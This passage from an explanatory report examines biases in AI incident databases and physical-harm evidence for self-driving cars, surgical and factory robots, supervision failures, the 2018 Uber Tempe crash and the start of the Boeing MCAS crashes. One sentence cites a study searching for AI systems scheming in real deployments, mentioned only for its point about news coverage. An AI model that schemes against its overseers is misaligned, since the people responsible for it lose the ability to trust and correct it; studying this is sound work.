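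Reporting can also change as a technology becomes familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. More public attention to AI leads to more reports, but individual incidents may get less coverage as the systems become routine. Under-reporting is probably the much larger problem, according to the paper. If under-reporting mostly affects harmless events, the share of recorded incidents that involve injury will rise even if the systems are no more dangerous.

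### What news-based records miss

Richards and colleagues write that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents, and that people submit only a very small fraction of the reported ones to the AI Incident Database. The interests of a few submitters can also affect which incidents it contains. Seven concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues think this may be because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

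Mengesha and colleagues note that biases at different stages of reporting multiply. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of one kind of event passed each of the six filters between an incident and the database, 26% would be recorded. If 50% of another kind passed each filter, fewer than 2% would be. Modest differences at each stage can therefore make one kind of event 17 times as likely to be recorded as another.

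Combining several databases does not remove the bias in which harms get recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, but warns that this method still favours acute, legally visible and alarming events over harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. For mediated physical harm, this probably means that the record includes a suicide followed by a lawsuit but not months of lost sleep or missed meals.

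Failures of software agents are also easy to miss when nobody gets hurt. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems scheming outside the laboratory, argues that news reports favour novel and emotive stories with significant, measurable harm, so they are unlikely to cover technical failures in which no one dies. Missing these failures makes physical harm look like a larger share of software-agent incidents than it is.

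Other industries with serious hazards systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this with AI. Researchers therefore have few ways to find out how many harmless events are missing from incident records.

#### Military systems, factories and hospitals

The CSET charts show 15 incidents in health and social work, no more than in education, and five in manufacturing and defence combined. These small numbers are a poor guide to how many people AI systems injure in wars, factories and hospitals, because the organisations involved have their own reasons for keeping incidents out of the news.

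- Armed forces can keep incidents secret. Mengesha and colleagues give terrorism-related incidents as an example of events that national-security interests keep out of the record. Some military cases do become public, and the physical harms in *The Law of Stop* include ones with missile-defence systems.
- A factory may record an injury only in its own files. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases are limited to what someone has published or volunteered, and that outsiders can't analyse incidents in a developer's internal records. The same is true of a factory's records unless it has to publish them.
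- In a hospital, the hard part is recognising that AI played a role. If software fails to flag a patient with sepsis and the patient dies, the notes may record only a death from sepsis. Richards and colleagues discuss one sepsis algorithm that did reach the AI Incident Database, after it made significantly more errors in use than its developer had advertised.

A company's fame also affects how many of its incidents are recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues say that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In their data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. A welding-robot maker is unlikely to get as much media attention.

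These gaps could bias the link between autonomy and harm in either direction. Many factory robots work without anyone approving their movements, so missing factory injuries would make autonomous machines look safer than they are, although CSET's definition of AI excludes robots that only follow fixed rules. In hospitals, doctors and nurses still make most of the decisions, so missing hospital injuries would make supervised systems look safer than they are and make the link between autonomy and harm look too strong. Missing weapon injuries could bias the result either way, since some weapons need an operator's approval to fire and others don't.

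New mandatory reports may not fill the gaps. The EU AI Act requires serious incidents with high-risk systems to be reported to national authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, no one has a mandate to combine these reports or share them publicly.

#### Novel machines

The press gives unusual machines attention that ordinary ones don't get. After the mall security robot bruised a small child, its operator published its first field incident report in the trade press. If a cleaner's trolley had done the same, staff would probably have apologised and treated the bruise without publishing a report.

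Incident databases also include events with no reported harm. For example, the OECD's monitor lists a human-supervised procedure in which a biotech start-up used an AI agent to choose a gene therapy and guide a robotic injector into the brain of a live mouse. Laboratories inject mice every day, and incident databases don't record those injections.

When these stories are about harmless events, they lower the share of recorded robot incidents that involve injury, as in the invented example. Stories about minor injuries raise the number of recorded injuries but lower their average severity, so a database could understate how deadly autonomous machines are relative to machines that make the news only when they kill someone.

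#### A test against mandatory reports

For self-driving cars, researchers can compare a news-based record with a more complete one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. One of the researchers works for the organisation that maintains the database, so the paper is not a hostile critique of it.

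If the news covered a steady fraction of collisions, the two series would rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant correlation. Companies reported at least one collision every month, but the database had no incidents in 54% of the months.

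Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once with each series. The two sets of results agreed barely more often than chance (kappa = 0.06). Several changes in the official series, including one in mid-2023 that probably reflects the suspension of Cruise's cars, had no matching change in the database.

The test has weaknesses. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, so a single story could change the pattern. It also appears to include some crashes outside California and some with supervised Teslas, which the official reports on test vehicles would not cover, so the two would differ even with perfect news coverage. The paper reports an overlap of 85 months, but its dates cover only 74. The test compares only the timing of incidents, so it doesn't measure how much the news exaggerates the share that involve injuries.

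News reports could not track self-driving cars' collisions, even though these cars get more press attention than almost any other machine. They are unlikely to do better for factory robots or hospital software. In California, self-driving car companies also have to report how many miles their cars drive autonomously, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile without relying on the news.

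## Road vehicles: crashes per mile at different levels of automation

Driving is the best available test of whether autonomy raises the rate of physical harm. A person driving unaided, a person supervising driver assistance and a system driving alone all do much the same job, so they can be compared. Police, insurers and regulators record the injuries, and the mileage of one large driverless fleet is also public.

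The data for driver assistance are the weaker part of this comparison. Companies have to report fewer of its crashes and often don't hear about them, and nobody has to report how many miles people drive with it switched on.

### What companies have to report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has used its Standing General Order to require named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving driver assistance (Level 2) or automated driving (Levels 3 to 5). According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the order applies if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, so a driver taking over just before impact does not exempt the crash from reporting.

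Operators of automated cars had to report any physical contact, however slight, until an amendment raised the threshold on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
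| Vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report monthly |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Report monthly, but only if the car struck something or was the only vehicle in the crash |

If a car rear-ends another at low speed, causing $3,000 of damage and a sore neck but no hospital visit, the company must report the crash when the car was driving itself, but not when a driver was supervising. NHTSA says the stricter rule is appropriate because automated systems do all the driving. It also rejected a request to stop collecting driver-assistance reports, which have informed many of its investigations.

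### Why the raw counts mislead

NHTSA forecasts about 3,704 crash reports a year for driver assistance and 5,425 for automated driving. The driver assistance forecast matches what the agency has received since the amendment. Carmakers have installed Level 2 driver assistance in millions of vehicles, far more than there are driverless cars, so automated driving looks much more dangerous at first sight.

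Much of that impression comes from the reporting rules. Of the 5,425 reports, 2,615 would be monthly reports of less serious crashes, which aren't required for driver assistance. The five-day reports aren't equivalent either, because they include crashes in which a vehicle was towed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Damage is unlikely to explain this difference, since the automated car is usually the one hit, often while stopped. Operators also collect cars that are barely damaged but can't resume driving on their own.

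Driver-assistance crashes are also harder for companies to detect. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than a rival because it knows about more of them. Some companies have also filed driver-assistance crashes as automated-driving crashes, and vice versa.

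The order doesn't collect mileage. NHTSA describes it as an early-warning system for defects, and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

Few recorded automated-driving crashes cause injuries. After merging duplicate reports and removing some crashes, such as those in car parks, Jang counted 2,450 crashes between 2021 and August 2026, of which 319 (13%) involved a deployed airbag or an injury more serious than a complaint of pain. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no deaths in the reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. People have died in cars with driver assistance, as in the 2016 Tesla crash, but the two records can't be compared without knowing how many miles each type of car drove.

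### More incidents, fewer per mile

Mengesha and colleagues report 537 automated-driving incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage and no injury. They estimate that automated cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4, even though the number of incidents nearly doubled.

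The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate. Mengesha and colleagues started with the roughly 170 million miles that Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless cars, had driven by the end of that year. They assumed that Waymo's share of the industry's miles was halfway between 49%, its share in an industry association's figures, and 68%, its share of crash reports. Using 49% would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68% would give about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls whichever share is used.

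The change in reporting rules is a more serious problem, and the calculation does not adjust for it. From June 2025, companies no longer had to report a crash if another vehicle hit their car and caused less than $1,000 of damage. If the rate had stayed at 9.4, the record would contain about 1,760 incidents for 2025, some 740 more than it does. To explain the whole fall, the new rules would have had to remove about three-quarters of the incidents after 16 June, assuming the miles were spread evenly over the year. That seems too many, because companies still had to report every crash in which their car struck something, but the new rules probably explain part of the fall.

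When most collisions are minor, a fall in the collision rate doesn't show that the injury rate fell. To test that, researchers need to count injury crashes separately from those that only damage property, and compare their rate with that of human drivers.

### Driverless Waymos and human drivers

Almost all the evidence on crashes per mile concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Teoh and colleagues note that other operators of highly automated cars publish few or no mileage figures, and that no national rule requires them to.

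The preprint by Teoh and colleagues is the most useful check on Waymo's own figures because they work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. They took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and narrowed them to 736 distinct crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They considered 22% of the crashes definitely or possibly reportable.

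Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. With only 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It uses the same federal reports but weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

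| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | Waymo |

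The last row is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Given random variation alone, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, so the result is statistically strong despite the small number of crashes.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed crash comparison covers 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the identifying number of each crash it counts so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. The independent IIHS study points in the same direction, but both studies depend on crash reports that the operators write themselves.

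#### An earlier comparison without miles

As Jang summarises it, an older study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars in similar conditions. The automated cars were less likely to crash than human-driven cars in most situations, but their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning. The study is sometimes mistaken for evidence about crash rates.

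The design is good for finding situations that automated cars handle badly relative to others. Because it starts from crashes rather than miles driven, it can't show how often either group crashes overall. It also includes both driver assistance and automated driving, which makes it harder to tell what the driver's supervision adds.

Jang avoids the second problem by looking only at driverless cars, but again compares types of crash rather than crash rates. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes count as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. Driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they ran into the back of another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

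Waymo's injury data show the same pattern. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 reported and 169 expected. These make up nearly half of the injury crashes in its data, so many of the remaining injuries probably happen when someone else drives into the Waymo car.

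Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars. If driverless cars do provoke other drivers, for example by braking without warning, the effect isn't large enough to make them get hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

### What else could explain the difference

#### Which crashes count

The result depends most on the threshold for counting a crash. Jang counted 455 crashes involving driverless Waymos from 2021 to 2024, including very minor ones. Dividing these by the same 50 million miles gives about 9.1 crashes per million, more than twice the human rate, though the comparison would be unfair because human drivers don't report every scratch to the police. The 68% finding therefore depends on three researchers' judgement of which crashes to leave out.

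Teoh and colleagues made that judgement from the operators' descriptions, which can omit important facts. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test and found that it labelled 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag "not reportable" because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the separate airbag field, but they could have missed other omitted facts. On a comparable set of crashes, Jang's method classed 26.8% as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, which would still put the driverless rate 61% below the human rate.

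Human drivers also fail to report many crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that about 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

#### City, roads and weather

The results vary widely between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure is based on about 555,000 Waymo miles. Human drivers would average only two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure is close to meaningless.

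San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo's own analysis found its cars' largest advantage in injury crashes there, at 90%. The two analyses cover different outcomes and years, but their benchmarks probably matter too. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time and where people crash more often. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Both analyses favour the driverless cars, but the large gap between their results for the same city shows how much the choice of comparison can matter.

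Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark Waymo uses is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A national average would therefore be a poor comparison for a fleet that drives in a few cities.

Both analyses leave out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the IIHS study. The cities also have almost no snow. Neither study adjusts for time of day, although crashes are generally more common late at night. According to Quartz (2026), analysts are also concerned that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. These limits don't undermine the result for the streets where the cars drive, but the same percentage can't be applied to motorways or snowy roads.

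#### Older cars and worse drivers

The human benchmark includes old cars, drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. Newer cars have better brakes and more safety features, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from the vehicle rather than the system driving it.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for all human drivers and for drivers of latest-generation cars. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newer cars, so vehicle age seems to explain very little of the difference.

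No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers because, according to Waymo, nobody knows how many miles they drive. Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver far too low a standard. That is a fair objection to concluding from these results that the cars are safe enough. But a city that wants to know whether driverless taxis would reduce injuries still needs to compare them with the average driver, because the traffic they would replace includes impaired and distracted drivers.

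#### Empty cars

Jang found that about 52% of driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to hurt. In his comparison, someone was injured in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with passengers in the car, and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

This should make Waymo's driving look safer in the injury rate than it is. If its cars always carried passengers and injuries rose in the same proportion as in Jang's data, the rate would be about 1.04 injury crashes per million miles, still 72% below the human benchmark. The airbag figures also support a large reduction, because an airbag deployment depends less on whether anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

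The crash rate also depends on whether empty miles are counted. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles would become about 2.6 per million miles with a passenger, which is 37% below the human rate. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, because human taxi drivers also travel between passengers and parents drive home alone after dropping off their children. But crashes on the extra empty trips matter to a city deciding whether to replace private journeys with robotaxis.

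#### Remote help

A car with an empty driver's seat may still get help from someone elsewhere. The federal form has a field for who was operating the car, but the "remote" option doesn't distinguish between a person who steers the car remotely and one who only gives advice.

Companies also fill in the field differently. For driverless cars, Waymo enters "none" and Cruise entered "remote", so a researcher who counts only "none" as driverless gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes to be possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% to 19% for other operators. If researchers used the field to grade autonomy, they would conclude that cars with remote operators have more serious crashes, but the data may only show a difference between two companies.

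### Deaths and serious incidents

The IIHS study found no deaths in Level 4 crashes, but this is weak evidence that Level 4 cars are less deadly than human drivers. US roads average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at the same rate Waymo's cars would cause roughly half a death over their 50 million driverless miles. A fleet with that death rate would have a more than 50% chance of recording no deaths over that distance.

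A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the national average. Waymo has driven further, but its public comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. The national average also includes motorways and rural roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets. Waymo's figures support a claim about deaths and serious injuries combined more strongly than a claim about deaths alone.

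Serious incidents have still happened. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in 2026 after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. In the 2023 Cruise case, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which then dragged her and probably injured her further. Teoh and colleagues caution that such cases may not represent the wider record.

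The number of cars in a recall doesn't show how many people were hurt. The 2023 Tesla recall was large because many cars had the driver-assistance feature. NHTSA tracks recalls separately from crash reports, so the two can't simply be added together.

### Driver assistance compared with driverless cars

Waymo's cars have more autonomy than any human-driven car, yet they are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim that more autonomy means more harm per mile. It doesn't show that Level 4 is safer than Level 2, because the human benchmark covers all kinds of human driving, from unassisted driving to driving with Level 2 systems, in unknown proportions.

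The insurance study comes closest to separating levels of automation, because it compares Waymo's driverless cars with the newest cars, many of which have advanced driver-assistance features. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. But the features include automatic emergency braking as well as Level 2 systems, and drivers may have had Level 2 switched off when they crashed.

A direct comparison would require knowing how many miles people drive with Level 2 switched on. Without that number, it is uncertain which crash rate is higher. Waymo has 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. If an airbag deployed in all 3,704 driver-assistance crashes that NHTSA expects to be reported each year, the recorded rate for driver assistance would equal Waymo's at about 12.8 billion Level 2 miles a year, or 0.4% of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2022. If people used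 Level 2 for more miles than that, its recorded rate would be lower than Waymo's.

That still wouldn't prove that driver assistance was safer. An unknown number of its crashes go unreported, and people often use it on motorways, where there are usually fewer crashes per mile than in cities. A fair comparison would need complete crash reports for both systems on the same kind of road.

Waymo's record also doesn't necessarily represent every driverless company. Jang's finding that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle in front holds without Waymo's data, but with a much wider margin of error. Other companies publish so little mileage data that a new operator with worse software could have a much higher injury rate, and readers couldn't tell from the available figures.

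Testing whether more autonomy causes more crashes requires comparing the same car with and without a supervising driver. In the IIHS data, 64 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened in driverless operation and 25 with a person supervising. Waymo publishes mileage only for the driverless cars, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for the supervised ones. If the supervised cars drove about 19.5 million miles, their crash rate was the same as that of the driverless cars. If they drove further, the supervised cars' rate was lower.

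Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because companies don't choose at random which cars to supervise. They tend to put a person behind the wheel when the software or the city is new, and to remove that person once the system has performed well. Supervised cars could therefore crash more often than unsupervised ones even if every supervisor made the car safer.

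## Injuries from supervised and remotely operated machines

Machines with very little autonomy can still injure many people. Surgical robots copy a surgeon's hand movements, and most factory robots repeat a programmed sequence, yet both have long injury records. Supervised machines, such as cars with driver assistance, add another danger because someone who has watched a reliable system for hours may react too late when it fails.

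### Surgical robots

The da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, turns the movements of a surgeon's hands into finer movements of instruments inside the patient. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, and from 2007 injuries and deaths together averaged about 83 per 100,000 operations.

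Some of this harm had causes other than the robot. The people who filed 86 death reports from 2000 to 2012 attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's medical history and 6 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports gave no cause. Malfunctions were involved in a much larger share of the injuries, 254 of 410 (62%). Sparks from instruments burned some patients, and broken pieces fell into the bodies of others.

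In 1,078 reports, instruments moved without a command, switched themselves on or off, or did not work. These reports included 52 injuries and two deaths. An instrument that moves by itself acts without anyone's approval, even though its designers gave it no autonomy. Coders using CSETv1 grade how a system operated at the time of the incident, so they could reasonably grade such a malfunction as more autonomous than ordinary use of the same robot.

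Death rates also vary widely between types of robotic surgery. For 2007 to 2013, Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated 52.2 deaths per 100,000 operations in a group made up mainly of heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Surgeons control the robot in both groups, so autonomy can't explain the ninefold difference. The higher rate is more likely due to more complex operations and less experience with the robot.

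Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations in reports from January 2015 to June 2025. That is about 8,800 injuries and 490 deaths in an estimated 15.9 million operations. The rates are lower than in the earlier study by Alemzadeh and colleagues, but surgery may not have become safer. The earlier study divided by US operations only, while 15.9 million looks more like a worldwide total, and the FDA probably receives reports of a smaller share of the injuries that happen abroad.

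Reported injuries were about 30 times as common per operation with the da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi models, although surgeons control all three. Part of the gap could be due to differences in patients, types of operation or how carefully people report problems with a newer model.

Unlike most AI incident data, these studies measure exposure, but many events go unreported. Hospitals' own studies found malfunctions in about 3% of robotic operations, roughly six times the rate in the FDA data. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled published studies and found injuries from malfunctions in about 0.01% of operations, or 10 per 100,000. That figure excludes injuries with other causes, such as a surgeon's mistake.

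Hardware failures also account for many of the reported problems with hip-replacement robots. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 adverse events in FDA reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation.

These figures don't show whether robots make surgery more dangerous. Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that the FDA data can't be used to compare robotic with non-robotic surgery, and many of the patients might have had the same complications without a robot. The da Vinci probably falls outside CSET's definition of AI, since it only copies the surgeon's movements.

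### Factory robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 such deaths in a national register of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one accident, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

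These robots are hard to place on a scale of autonomy. A welding robot is highly autonomous in the sense that nobody approves each of its movements, but it makes few decisions. Murashov and colleagues wrote in 2016 that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. Such a robot goes through the same motion whether or not somebody is in the way. Layne thinks most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which CSET's definition of AI would mostly exclude.

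The standard precaution is to cut the robot's power and lock the switch before anyone enters its cage. This gives people control over whether the robot can move, so the maintenance deaths support the idea that machines are safer when people can stop them. The deaths also show that a machine with no intelligence can be dangerous when people can't stop it.

Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, but had no measure of exposure. Over the same period, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot may have fallen. Confirming this would require US figures on robots and the hours people spent near them.

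Even the number of deaths is uncertain. ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics* cites an earlier count of 61 for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. Both counts came from keyword searches of the same register, so the researchers probably used different search terms or rules for what counts as a robot. Layne says there is no unambiguous definition of a robot and that his search may have missed cases.

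Non-fatal injuries are much more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, and mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly broke bones in the legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. The two totals aren't comparable because the American one covers only severe injuries.

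*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to sorting injuries by autonomy. Of 1,076 claims, 815 (76%) involved robots in collaborative work and 34 (3%) involved autonomous or automatic robots. The researchers couldn't classify the rest.

The low share for autonomous robots does not show that they are safer, because it could mean that few people worked near them. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers. Their "collaborative" category also covers tasks such as assembly, welding and handling materials, whether or not a person approves the robot's movements.

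Many of the claims had little to do with how the robot moved. Overexertion, for instance from lifting robot parts, accounted for 222 claims, and slips, trips and falls for 114. The robot was unpowered in 202 claims. A study of autonomy that counted every "robot-related" injury would include many that no change in autonomy could have prevented.

### How supervision fails

A driver-assistance car does most of the driving but needs a person to catch its mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a poor division of labour. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator everything else, including rare emergencies. The operator gets less practice but has to take over when the job is hardest. Bainbridge also noted that people can't keep watching closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

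In a car, the failure usually develops in stages. The system works well for weeks, so the driver checks the road less often and loses track of nearby traffic and of what the system is responding to. When the system makes a mistake, the driver has to look up, understand the situation, choose what to do and do it, while a car going 60 miles an hour travels about 27 metres every second.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, uses incidents from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm. One is "failures of human oversight", which includes crashes in which a driver failed to correct a driver-assistance system. NHTSA calls the underlying problem "automation complacency", meaning that people trust the system too much and tend to stop paying attention when monitoring it.

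According to Hoffmann, NHTSA found many crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot returned control to the driver less than one second before impact. That is too late for a driver to do much. But the late handover did not necessarily cause these crashes, because the system may disengage only once it can no longer avoid a collision, and the driver could have braked earlier without waiting for a handover.

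Hoffmann also mentions fatal driver-assistance crashes as examples of AI failure, and says several mechanisms can operate at once. If a car fails to detect a lorry while its driver is looking at a phone, both the AI and the supervision have failed. Counting the crash under only one heading would leave out one of the causes.

Experiments broadly support Bainbridge's argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better in routine conditions and their workload tended to fall, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. The paper combined the results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effect better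 than its size.

The effect may not apply everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the expected trade-off when professional operators worked in realistic simulations of a nuclear plant. Much of the earlier evidence came from simpler laboratory tasks. But nuclear operators, unlike most drivers, train extensively and work in teams, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary drivers can supervise a car well.

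Driver monitoring is meant to keep people attentive, usually by checking their hands or eyes and warning them if they seem distracted. In 2024, IIHS studied 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for about a month. The drivers learned the timing of the car's reminders and responded soon enough to prevent stronger warnings. The reminders changed their behavior, but a driver who touches the wheel in time may still not be watching the road.

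### The Uber crash in Tempe

The test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a supervisor in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
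| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but doesn't recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger, then waits one second before acting, a delay meant to prevent braking for false alarms |
| About 1 | The supervisor looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
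| 0.02 | The supervisor takes the wheel |

The car was driving itself with a human on the loop, meaning that the supervisor could take over at any time. But she wasn't watching the road for most of the time in which a person could have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the car because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its supervisors and for doing too little about automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

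Less autonomy would probably have helped, because an attentive person driving the car would have had several seconds to slow down. A second employee might also have noticed that the supervisor was looking at her phone.

But giving the machine more authority to brake would probably have helped too. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. Uber also included the one-second delay partly because it expected the supervisor, who was relying on the software, to deal with emergencies.

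Removing the supervisor would not have saved Herzberg, and it probably wouldn't have made the crash much worse, since the supervisor did almost nothing before the impact. But it would have left nobody to correct the software's mistakes on all its other trips, including those when the supervisor was paying attention.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if its angle to the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea soon afterwards, killing all 189 people on board.

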